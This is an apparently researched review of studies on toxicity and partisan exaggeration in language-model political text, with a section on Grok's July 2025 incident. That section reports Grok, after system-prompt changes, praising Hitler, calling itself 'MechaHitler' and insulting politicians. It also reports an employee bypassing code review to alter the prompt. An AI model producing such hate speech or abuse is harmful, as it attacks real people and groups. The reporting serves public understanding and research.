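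The more detailed Perspective scores did change. Churina and Jaidka report fewer direct attacks and less spam, while sarcasm and incoherence remained about as common. Neither the instruction nor removing uncivil posts from the training data reliably improved the quality of the arguments, and some of the polite replies were long but had little substance.

In one of their examples, the model was told to be polite and wrote "Let's start a conversation and share ideas", followed by a call for accountable government and the hashtag "#sheisacrook". The tone is friendly, but the hashtag is an accusation and a partisan slogan. This single example shows that a model told to be polite can still produce polarised wording. A user who wants neutral vocabulary probably has to ask for it separately.

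The effect of politeness instructions also depends on a model's training data. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, an instruction to be respectful made almost no difference on RealToxicityPrompts to the model trained only on clean text, but it nearly halved the toxicity of the model whose training data included 4chan. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minorities, the instruction reduced the toxicity of both models.

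### Replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit

GPT-3.5 Turbo is a single old model, so a broader study is a useful comparison. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine models from six families write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's r/politics forum. All nine were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and most had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers also had a real user's reply to each post.

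The researchers began with a bare request for a reply and then added help in four steps: a description of the user, ten of the user's past replies, relevant older posts by the same user, and fine-tuning. After each step, they trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. Random guessing would be right half the time.

When models were given the description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model on every platform. The description made no difference or slightly worsened the imitation, so replies to the bare request were about as easy to spot. Past replies and older posts improved the imitation. Fine-tuning had mixed results and helped mainly the instruction-tuned models. When Pagan and colleagues generated 20 replies to each message and picked the most human-looking one, the classifier was still right 70 to 80 per cent of the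 time.

Base versions of Llama, Mistral and the Swiss model Apertus were harder to detect than instruction-tuned models. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than a much smaller one. Pagan and colleagues conclude that training a model to be helpful and harmless also gives its writing a recognisable style.

To find out what distinguished the models' text from human text, the researchers trained a second classifier on measurable features such as word count, emoji and toxicity (scored with Detoxify's original version). Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly all models on all three platforms. Giving the models past replies and other help largely corrected their use of hashtags and emoji, but on X and Reddit toxicity became even more important relative to the other features.

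Toxicity would be equally useful to the classifier whether the models were always ruder than people or always more polite, and Pagan and colleagues do not state in their text which was the case. According to a news article quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, the models' toxicity scores were "consistently lower than authentic human replies across all three platforms". This agrees with the GPT-3.5 results, but it is second-hand, and the quotation doesn't specify which of the five set-ups it covers. The set-up matters because *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) reports that replies written from a user's past posts tend to be more toxic than those posts. It is possible that the models were too mild on a plain request and too harsh once they had examples to copy.

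### Are the models civil, or just bad at arguing?

Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the study by Pagan and colleagues. Downes supposed that the low toxicity was "a good thing" and that it reflected poorly on people. Futurism's *Tongue Tied* described AI as "falling terribly short" at getting into arguments on social media.

Churina and Jaidka's results offer some support for the kinder view. The few-shot arguments were less toxic than the human tweets and had a higher mean respect score (0.52 against 0.38), but the tweets were replies to members of Congress, which are an easy standard to beat. Compared with posts from Change My View, a well-run forum, the few-shot text was less toxic but scored slightly lower for respect and much lower for compassion (0.47 against 0.61).

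Churina and Jaidka had a language model rate how strongly each text disagreed with or criticised another view, from 0 to 12, and human annotators closely agreed with the ratings. The human posts and the output of the fine-tuned models both averaged about 8, while GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning averaged between 0.9 and 1.8. Its text was mild largely because it hardly disagreed with anyone, which left little occasion for insults, so the mildness is weak evidence that the model argued civilly.

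Wang and colleagues found that Reddit comments probably written with a model's help tended to move towards the position of the post they answered. When the commenter and the poster were already on the same side, the discussion was more partisan, though pleasant in tone.

The models' text is also more uniform than human writing. On Perspective's curiosity measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompted arguments always averaged around 0.93, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Human posts averaged between 0.32 and 0.70, with standard deviations roughly seven to ten times as large. Even models that researchers have altered to produce abuse show little variety. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult*, Pletenev, Panchenko and Moskovskiy (2025) used altered versions of Llama 3 and Qwen to rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones, and the models kept reusing a small stock of insults. Programs trained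 on these sentences to clean up toxic text performed up to 30 per cent worse than programs trained on human examples.

Pagan and colleagues found that the set-ups that made replies sound more human also moved them further in meaning from what the real user had said. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the mild text the tested models write by default fails to reproduce how people argue. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A letter to a senator doesn't need insults, although a draft that avoids disagreement may be useless. For a researcher simulating voters, the missing anger is an error in the data. Fine-tuning on real posts can correct the average toxicity without making the replies realistic in other ways.

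The disagreement scores come from one old model, and newer ones may be more willing to take a firm position. A better test of civility would be to ask current models to argue as forcefully as they can against a view, and compare their tone with that of people who disagree just as strongly.

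## What happens when a model writes as a partisan

A persona prompt can make a model's usually mild political text more partisan and more toxic, but the size of the effect depends on what the prompt contains. A political label alone produces very different results from a sample of a real person's posts.

### ChatGPT in 2023

In *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, an early test of personas, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) had the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023 speak as 90 personas, including politicians, journalists, dictators and unnamed characters such as "a good person". They asked each persona about more than 120 subjects, such as countries, religions and professions. For each subject they collected five answers and kept the highest Perspective score.

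| Persona | Average of the highest scores |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| "A good person" | 0.06 |
| Democratic politicians | 0.25 |
| Republican politicians | 0.27 |
| Conservative journalists | 0.29 |
| Liberal journalists | 0.30 |
| Dictators | 0.40 |
| "A terrible person" | 0.64 |

The study's headline finding is that a persona can make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic, based on a comparison of the first and last rows. For American politicians, the increase was about two and a half times. The parties differed by only 0.02, and among journalists, the liberal personas scored slightly higher.

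Most of these figures also come from requests to say something bad about the subject. When Deshpande and colleagues left out the word "bad", the average across personas fell from 0.28 to 0.17. When the model completed half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, personas of politicians from both parties scored 0.12, barely above the 0.09 for no persona. The study is good evidence that an assigned persona affects toxicity, but weak evidence about partisans. Its personas were mostly famous people, and toxicity was higher for those that an older OpenAI model rated as bad (a correlation of 0.7), so the results may not apply to ordinary voters, who have no such reputation.

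### Imitating 1,186 users of X

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues had models imitate ordinary people instead. From a public dataset of 21 million interactions on X about the 2024 American election, they chose 1,186 users with at least 50 earlier tweets. Six models then replied to the same tweets as these users, so almost all of the 3,893 human replies have a counterpart from each model.

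The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smaller Gemma 3, two Mistral models with 7 and 123 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's V2 (7 billion) and V3 (671 billion). Each model received two prompts. The zero-shot prompt described the user only by political leaning, given as a number from −1 (left) to +1 (right) with a short explanation of the scale. The few-shot prompt gave the user's username, biography and 30 past tweets, but did not state the leaning. Both prompts included the conversation so far and asked for a reply of no more than 100 characters.

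One of the original tweets warned that people who refused to vote for Biden were putting democracy at risk. The real user replied that people should think before voting for Biden. Gemma 3, given that user's past tweets, began its reply with "Exactly!" and ended it with "Sleepy Joe is a menace!" The reply matches the user's politics and uses fitting slogans, but it agrees with a tweet that the user opposed.

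Nudo and colleagues call the general pattern generative exaggeration, meaning that a model imitating a person overstates that person's most noticeable traits.

### Ideological consistency

To measure whether replies matched a user's politics, Nudo and colleagues ran a stance classifier on the tweets and counted each as −1 (pro-Democrat), 0 (neutral) or +1 (pro-Republican). They averaged 50 tweets per user and rounded the result to a category *C*ᵢ. This is −1 for averages below −0.25, +1 for averages above 0.25, and 0 in between. If *s*ᵢₖ is the label of user *i*'s reply *k*, and a group of users has *R* replies in total, the group's ideological consistency is

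1 − (1/*R*) Σ |*C*ᵢ − *s*ᵢₖ| / 2

For a Republican user, a pro-Republican reply gets a penalty of 0, a neutral one 0.5 and a pro-Democrat one 1. The researchers calculated the score separately for the people and the models that imitated them.

The best imitation is the one whose consistency score is closest to the person's own, which is not necessarily the highest score. Suppose 30 per cent of someone's tweets favour the Republicans and the rest are neutral. The average is 0.3, so this person counts as Republican, and if the replies follow the same pattern, their consistency is 0.65. A model that wrote only pro-Republican replies would score a perfect 1 but would exaggerate the person's partisanship.

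When DeepSeek was given only a user's political leaning, about 45 per cent of the replies it wrote as a Republican were pro-Republican. When it was given past tweets, 95 per cent were. For neutral users, its share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 per cent. The consistency score understates this fall because a single reply for a neutral user can lower the score by at most 0.5. By the formula, DeepSeek's score for neutral users fell only from about 0.86 to 0.57.

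Most of the other models changed in the same direction. The classifier labelled 48 per cent of all human replies neutral. For five of the six models, the share was between 7 and 18 per cent once they had past tweets. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 36 per cent and came closest to the users' real political output.

The classifier's labels for the human replies may not be reliable enough for this comparison. DeepSeek V3 wrote 1,130 pro-Republican replies in total, so if 95 per cent of its replies for Republican users were pro-Republican, those users can account for at most about 1,190 replies. But the classifier labelled 1,234 of the human replies pro-Republican, so some must have come from people it had classed as neutral or Democratic. Those people may sometimes have switched sides, but the classifier may also have misread terse or sarcastic replies. Such errors would make real people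 look less consistent than they are, and the models more exaggerated by comparison.

### Toxicity and the user's own tweets

About 5 per cent of the human replies had a Perspective toxicity score above 0.6. The rate was low for all six models when they were given only a political leaning. Adding past tweets made their replies more toxic, and both of Google's models then exceeded the human rate.

Nudo and colleagues also compared each reply with the 30 tweets in its prompt. If *t* is the reply's toxicity score and *r*ⱼ the score of past tweet *j*, the reply's percentile rank is

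*P*(*t*) = (1/30) Σⱼ **1**(*r*ⱼ ≤ *t*)

where **1** counts 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A reply that scores at or above 24 of the user's 30 tweets has a rank of 0.8. A model that imitated the user's range faithfully would average about 0.5, and only about one reply in 31 would score above all the past tweets.

Nearly all the models produced replies that mostly scored above 0.5. The larger Mistral and DeepSeek models tended to score towards the upper end of the scale. An unusually large number of replies from Google's models scored at the very top, meaning they were at least as toxic as anything in the prompt.

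A reply can rank high without being offensive. If all of someone's past tweets score below 0.05, a reply that scores 0.06 has a rank of 1 and is still harmless. A model can therefore overshoot most users without often crossing the 0.6 threshold.

The percentile also compares replies with past tweets, not with the user's real reply. People may well be ruder than usual when they answer a provocative post. Nudo and colleagues give percentile ranks only for the models' replies, so some of the overshoot could be normal human behaviour. The comparison with the 5 per cent rate is better evidence that Google's models were too toxic, because it uses real replies to the same tweets.

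### Hashtags and emojis

Political symbols show the exaggeration most clearly. DeepSeek, working from past tweets, used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did. Hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 were up to 10 to 15 times as common as in human replies, but a few, including #oldmantrump, were slightly less common.

The paper's text gives overall figures only for pro-Democrat replies, but its supplement has counts for all of them. They work out as follows per 100 replies:

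| | Hashtags, leaning only | Hashtags, past tweets | Emojis, leaning only | Emojis, past tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 7 | 15 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 | 39 | 27 | 11 | 116 |
| Mistral 123B | 23 | 42 | 18 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B | 75 | 74 | 211 | 283 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58 | 59 | 30 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 58 | 62 | 52 | 110 |

The real users wrote 2 hashtags and 32 emojis per 100 replies. Four of the six models used emojis at or below the human rate until they had past tweets to imitate, which fits the account that exaggeration grows with context. Hashtags don't fit that account, because the models used far more than the real users even when the prompt contained no examples, and past tweets made Google's models use fewer.

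Nudo and colleagues also conclude that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but their counts of hashtags and emojis suggest the opposite. Real users put more emojis in pro-Republican replies (49 per 100) than in pro-Democrat ones (30), but when given past tweets, all six models put more in pro-Democrat replies. All six also inflated hashtags more in pro-Democrat replies. The conclusion may hold for particular slogans or for toxicity, but not in general.

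The models' vocabulary was also narrow. The researchers measured variety as ln(*types* + 1) / ln(*tokens* + 1), where *tokens* is the number of words in a collection of tweets and *types* is the number of different words. The models' wording was more varied than people's in a handful of tweets but became more repetitive over thousands, as one would expect if a model reused a limited set of phrases for every Democrat or every Republican.

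### Why models might exaggerate

Nudo and colleagues say that training favours slogans and party labels because these words are very good predictors of the text around them. They present this as the cause but did not test it, and it is a doubtful description of training. The standard penalty for a base model is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and every token counts equally. A model that minimised this penalty perfectly would write #MAGA about as often as people do in the same context. If training is responsible, instruction tuning is the more likely cause. Comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same prompts would help to settle the question.

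Copying from the examples is a simpler explanation. It fits toxicity and emojis, which were mostly low until the prompt contained past tweets, but it doesn't fit the hashtags. Copying also can't explain the overshoot by itself, since a model that copied tweets at random would have an average toxicity rank of about 0.5. To overshoot, the model would have to copy the most striking tweets more often than the dull ones.

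A low temperature could have a similar effect. At a temperature close to zero, a model that would otherwise write a partisan reply 60 per cent of the time would write one almost every time, and so exaggerate a moderate tendency in the user it imitates.

The 100-character limit leaves room for an insult or a slogan but little room to give a reason. A quarter of the human replies were longer than 127 characters. When given past tweets, Google's models wrote the shortest replies and were also the ones that exceeded the human toxicity rate. But the limit was the same with and without past tweets, so it can't explain why toxicity rose when the researchers added them. It doesn't explain the hashtags either, because the two small models from Mistral and DeepSeek often ignored the limit and used the most hashtags.

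The choice of tweets probably matters more. All 30 came from a collection about the election, so someone who posts mainly about football would look to the model like someone who posts only about the election. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a user's general history might have given different results. In the few-shot prompt, they also told the model that the biography reflected the user's "ideology" and should guide the reply's tone and priorities. They argue that prompt design doesn't cause the exaggeration, but their experiment can't support that claim because they compared only two prompts, which differed in several ways at once.

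### Removing partisan lines from a persona

A later experiment varied the persona one piece at a time. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from respondents to the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey. A full persona included the respondent's party, 2020 vote, ideology, background and hobbies, the issues they considered important, and the groups and politicians they loved or hated.

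The researchers had each persona rate both parties from 0 to 100 and used the gap between the ratings to measure affective polarisation. With full personas, the gap was 15 points wider than in the respondents' own answers. Removing the list of loves and hates from the personas brought the gap into line with the survey. Removing the party and the vote as well made it smaller than in the survey.

Questions about character gave a different result. With a full persona, every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. Removing the party label from the persona changed these answers, while removing the loves and hates hardly affected them.

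Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the exaggeration is caused by salience. A survey records where people stand on an issue but not always how much they care, and a persona turns each answer into a standing instruction. Someone who mentions their party only when an interviewer asks, once every four years, becomes a persona that acts on it in every post. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" to the personas did not weaken the effect of their politics. These results make the prompt a more plausible cause of the exaggeration than any special weight given to slogans during training, although the experiment measured attitudes and choices, not the wording of posts.

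No version of the persona was accurate on every measure. With all three partisan elements removed, 46 per cent of Democratic and 22 per cent of Republican personas said they would follow someone from the other party. In a study of real Twitter users in 2012, the figures were 33 and 20 per cent.

The main results come from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, but the pattern also held for GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a newer Mistral model, which is the closest thing to a replication on 2026 models. Other recent work suggests that exaggeration is common but not universal. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), partisan personas pushed six open-weight models further apart over which political messages they supported, especially when the messages used persuasion techniques. But when models judged the credibility of headlines in *Evaluating LLMs as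 Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-5.2 came close to the real differences between partisans, Gemma understated them, and Llama showed none. All three studies rely on ratings and choices, so they leave open whether the newest models still overdo insults and hashtags.

### Missing dissent on a simulated Reddit

GPT-4's imitation of Reddit comments from the 2016 election had almost the opposite fault. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) removed real comments from threads on two supporters' forums, r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton. GPT-4 wrote a replacement for each, using the same user's comments from 2015 as a guide. The experiment covered 487 users and about 10,700 comments. GPT-4 also labelled each text as for, against or neutral towards the forum's candidate.

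When GPT-4 had no information about the author, 1.8 per cent of its comments in the Trump forum and 0.6 per cent in the Clinton forum opposed the candidate. When it was given the real histories, such comments almost disappeared, even though it had classified 22.3 per cent of the histories in the Trump forum and 11.0 per cent in the Clinton forum as opposing the candidate. At most about 1 per cent of the generated comments contained violent language.

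Cirulli and colleagues also tried invented histories. Models wrote supportive comments more than half the time when given a history in favour of the candidate, but wrote hostile comments less than 30 per cent of the time when given a hostile one. The anti-Trump history was not ideal, because it contained complaints about Trump's time in office although the threads date from 2016. This could reasonably have made it hard for a model to fit the history into the conversation.

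The loss of dissent is probably real but smaller than it looks from the percentages. The comments that GPT-4 replaced were mostly neutral about the candidates, so even a perfect imitation would have contained less opposition than the histories. The figure of 22.3 per cent is also surprisingly high for a fan forum, so GPT-4 probably misread some sarcasm. The researchers also used a temperature of 0, at which a minority view may never appear. They got similar results when they varied the temperature for the real histories, so the temperature can't be the whole explanation.

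Cirulli and colleagues think GPT-4 avoids dissent because OpenAI designed it as a helpful assistant, and perhaps because disagreeing requires a counter-argument. The first explanation fits Wang and colleagues' finding that Reddit comments written with a model's help tend to echo the post they answer.

The results from X and Reddit may share an explanation, which is that the models overproduced whatever was most prominent in the prompt. On X, 30 partisan tweets dominated the prompt, and the neutral replies disappeared. In the Reddit fan forums, the thread was full of supporters, and the dissenters disappeared. The experiments differed in their models, platforms and instructions, so this is only a plausible reading, but it implies that a simulated electorate could lose both its moderates and its dissenters.

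### When models answer one another

The experiments on X and Reddit stopped after a single reply. In longer simulations, many copies of a model, usually called agents, write to one another under different personas. Without special instructions, even exaggerated partisans tend to make each other less angry over time.

*The Social Laboratory* (2025) describes 362 debates between agents running on a small Llama model. The agents usually ended with similar positions, and debates of seven rounds ended in more agreement than debates of three. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) reports the same tendency in five models. When an agent with strong opinions faced a hostile neighbour, it always either moved towards the neighbour's view or stayed where it was. Two opposed communities remained divided only when the researchers gave the agents a confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information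 that supports their existing beliefs.

Opinions generally drifted towards neutral even when agents were based on real election data. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2025) modelled 100 agents on Twitter users from the 2022 Italian election and ran them for 21 simulated days. They gave each agent a party coalition, opinions on subjects such as immigration and nuclear energy, and a typical level of toxicity.

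The agents' toxicity varied less than that of real users and followed a different pattern. In the real data, hostility within coalitions was spread fairly evenly across the four, while in one example from the simulations it was concentrated in two of them. Composta and colleagues also report that about 98 per cent of the correlations between simulated and real toxicity within coalitions were not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because each correlation compared only four coalitions, and with four points a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant.

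*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used the same simulation software to imitate a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. The simulation was more toxic than the real forum, with a mean toxicity score of 0.143. The researchers attribute this to the toxic tendencies they had written into some personas and to their use of a model without the usual safety training. A simulation's toxicity may therefore reflect how researchers set it up more than the community it represents.

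Michailidis and colleagues found the same dependence in a simulated version of Twitter, where agents shared posts and decided whom to follow. They measured segregation with the E–I index,

(*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*)

where *E* is the number of links between the parties and *I* the number within them. Complete segregation gives −1. With full personas, the 500 agents formed almost no links across party lines. Without the partisan lines, the share of such links approached the 21.5 per cent that another study had found among American state legislators on Twitter. Removing the same information only from the agents' public biographies made little difference. A researcher who used full personas could easily have blamed the platform for a division that the prompts had created.

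Hostility can still spread if one agent starts it. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of Reddit-style discussions with GPT-4o mini. The discussions in each pair differed only in whether the first agent to reply was told to be hostile or constructive. The later agents had neutral instructions, but after a hostile first reply their average Detoxify score was 0.27 higher when they could read the whole conversation and 0.17 higher when they could see only the message they were answering. A campaign simulation with a single abusive persona could therefore end up with many rude participants, and researchers who looked only at average toxicity might blame all of them equally.

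Errors can also build up from round to round, which *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) calls simulation drift. Even if the agents start with real people's opinions, each round moves them a little further from what those people would think, and the models become worse at predicting human reactions as the gap grows.

The longest record comes from Chirper.ai, a social network on which every account is an agent. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts that 32,000 agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. They found that 31 per cent of the agents had posted something toxic at least once, using a Perspective threshold of 0.5. Toxic posts could still have been rare, because the average agent wrote about 220 posts. If all agents had posted equally often and with the same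 risk, a toxic rate of less than 0.2 per cent per post would have produced that share. The true rate is probably higher, since some agents were more toxic than others.

Hashemi and Macy classed 7,185 agents as liberal and 943 as conservative based on their posts, and the conservative agents used more toxic language. Users had written short character descriptions for most of the agents, so this could reflect how people imagine conservatives as much as how models portray them. Over time, agents' posts resembled their descriptions less, and agents that followed each other became more alike. A partisan persona that starts as a caricature may therefore be much less distinctive a few months later.

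## Model-written political text in public use

Laboratory experiments can't show how often people encounter toxic political text from a model in everyday life. Some evidence comes from X, where Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public under its own name. Further evidence comes from Reddit, where people rarely mention whether a model helped them write a comment.

### System prompts

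A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator of a service places before every conversation. The software joins it to the user's request and any earlier messages, so it affects the probability of every token in the reply. If a model normally calls a minister's plan "idiotic" 10 per cent of the time, a line such as "Be blunt and don't worry about causing offence" might raise that to 40 per cent. Because the line precedes every conversation, it could make the model ruder to all users, including those who ask politely.

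A persona prompt can have a similar effect. Users often write their own persona prompts and so know what they contain, but they usually can't see the system prompt. Operators can also change the system prompt quickly, whereas fine-tuning takes new data and computing time. The programmer Lucas Hansen said that a new system prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour without a full update (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*).

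In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered questions on various topics with false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company said an employee had bypassed its code review process. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) adds that xAI blamed a change to the system prompt and then published the prompt.

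### Grok in July 2025

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. PolitiFact reports that the company changed Grok's published system prompt over that holiday weekend. It added instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Grok was still supposed to substantiate such claims.

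Some of the answers that followed were partisan without being rude. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", partly because their policies "promote divisive ideologies", and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

The abuse followed a second change. In a statement reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, xAI dates this change to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. An update to other code in the system had added old instructions to Grok's prompt. Someone who read only the published prompt would probably have missed them.

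Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and eWeek reports that one reply linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X on 8 July, after about 16 hours. A similar failure occurred in 2016, when Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler less than a day after its release.

xAI tested the added instructions to find the cause and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused or answered responsibly. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*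 quotes a similar explanation from Musk, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

The explanation is plausible and fits the laboratory finding that models overproduce whatever is most prominent in the prompt. However, xAI's statement includes no results from its experiments, so outsiders can't check it. The company also stressed that the faulty update was independent of the underlying language model. But the model also matters, because a system prompt changes how likely a model is to write something it can already write.

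It is also unclear how much the weekend's changes contributed. The line permitting politically incorrect claims isn't among the three that xAI blamed. But according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, xAI removed that line from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in use, after its antisemitic posts. The prompt for its successor, Grok 4, contained a similar line.

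### Official responses and later incidents

On 9 July, Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace blocked access to some of Grok's posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), and prosecutors opened an investigation. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities objected to insults against President Erdogan, modern Turkey's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Turkish law allows up to four years in prison for such insults. The case was based on about 50 posts, and The Independent's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025) mentions vulgarities about Erdogan's late mother. The timing suggests that the faulty update caused the posts, although xAI's statement doesn't mention Turkey.

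xAI deleted the added instructions, tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong and promised to publish the new system prompt. A week later it had to change the prompts again. As Willison (2025) recorded on a blog, Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The company added a line requiring responses to come from Grok's "independent analysis". Abusive output can therefore return through a chatbot's own web searches after the operator has removed the original cause.

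Grok's answers remained politically slanted after xAI deleted the abusive instructions from its system prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises a test in which the New York Times put political questions to Grok under successive versions of the prompt. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Changing a system prompt can evidently shift a chatbot's politics quickly, but not on every subject.

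In September, a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account, citing national security and public order. The authorities had not yet applied the order when Nazli (2025) reported it in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*.

In a later case, on 10 March 2026, a user on X asked Grok in German for a vulgar "roast", or mocking insult, of the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter. Grok's reply contained expletives about the minister and her work, according to Reuters' *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (2026). She filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult, and Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint* reports that prosecutors in Bern opened an investigation. The case is harder in one respect than that of the Austrian editor who called Jörg Haider an idiot, because the editor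 wrote the insult himself and gave a reason for it, while here a user requested the insult and a company's software wrote it.

The lawsuits of late 2026 mostly concern images. In November, two American attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's ability to create sexualised images, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). That month, one of those companies denied liability for fake images of a British lawmaker, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

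### How often Grok's replies were toxic

Incidents like these prove that a chatbot can produce abuse in public, but not how often. The 50 posts in the Turkish case could be a large or a tiny share of what Grok wrote in Turkish that week. A chatbot that wrote 100,000 replies a day and insulted someone in one of every thousand would produce 100 insulting replies a day, enough to cause a scandal.

Estimating how often Grok's replies are toxic requires a sample that includes ordinary replies. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 conversations involving Grok from March to early October 2025, containing about 1.1 million posts. Many were about politics, including the war in Ukraine and Nigerian elections. The multilingual version of Detoxify flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 per cent, as toxic.

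Three annotators read the flagged replies and found that users had prompted most of the toxicity. Some had assigned Grok a persona, such as one who asked it to translate a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words. Others had sworn at Grok, and it had answered in the same tone. This supports xAI's view that copying a user's tone was part of the problem, and suggests that the copying wasn't confined to the 16 hours in July.

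Some of the flagged replies used rude words without being real insults, like the translation about the floods. Others were real insults, including one that opened with "Yo, dipshit" and then explained why the Defense Department had removed a web page about a Black general. The rate also leaves out replies that were partisan but polite, such as Grok's answer to a user who asked it to choose among three Nigerian politicians.

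Detoxify flagged no identity attacks, although the collection period includes the antisemitic posts of July. There are several possible reasons. Migliarini and colleagues warn that moderators may have deleted the worst replies before the team could collect them, so the true rate is probably higher than 0.09 per cent. The team also collected fewer conversations in July, about 150 for every six hours, which would give around 400 for the whole incident. Detoxify may also have missed hostile remarks in clean language, such as insinuations about Jewish surnames.

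*Asking Grok* (2026) began with a random sample of 452,045 Grok replies from March to May 2025, but kept only 169,137 (37 per cent) in its final data. It excluded cases where the reply or the user's post was no longer available, threads that Grok had started, and replies by other automated accounts.

Public attention is also a poor guide to how often Grok's replies are abusive. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's posts attracted 37.5 per cent fewer replies than human users' posts in the same conversation. Most people therefore hear about the rare abusive replies without ever seeing the thousands of ordinary ones.

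### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Grok's posts carry its name, but most text that people write with a chatbot's help doesn't. Wang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such text on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, where their data suggested that partisans had moved apart while becoming more civil. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after it. Because political talk also changes with the seasons, they subtracted the change over the same months one year earlier:

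effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It assumes that, without ChatGPT, the change would have been the same in both winters. The data consist of 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 people who had each commented at least once between June and the start of December 2021. Wang and colleagues sorted them into liberal-leaning, neutral and conservative-leaning groups by the partisan phrases they had used in that period.

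The table shows the changes for the two partisan groups, calculated from the published estimates. A negative change in slant is a move towards liberal phrasing.

| | Slant, liberals | Slant, conservatives | Toxicity, liberals | Toxicity, conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter 2021–22 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 |
| Change in winter 2022–23 | −0.0001 | −0.0003 | −0.0027 | −0.0014 |
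| Estimated effect of ChatGPT | −0.0030 | +0.0026 | −0.0022 | −0.0017 |

Wang and colleagues call the shift in slant substantial because it would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30 per cent of comments on its side. They say the fall in toxicity would move a typical comment into the least toxic 20 per cent.

Both descriptions make small changes sound large. Most comments have a slant score of about zero, so a very slight shift can move a comment past many others. The median toxicity score is 0.003, and a quarter of comments score 0.001 or less, so the typical comment was harmless before and after the change. A fall of 0.002 is about 1 per cent of the mean toxicity score of 0.173.

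### A shift in the comparison year

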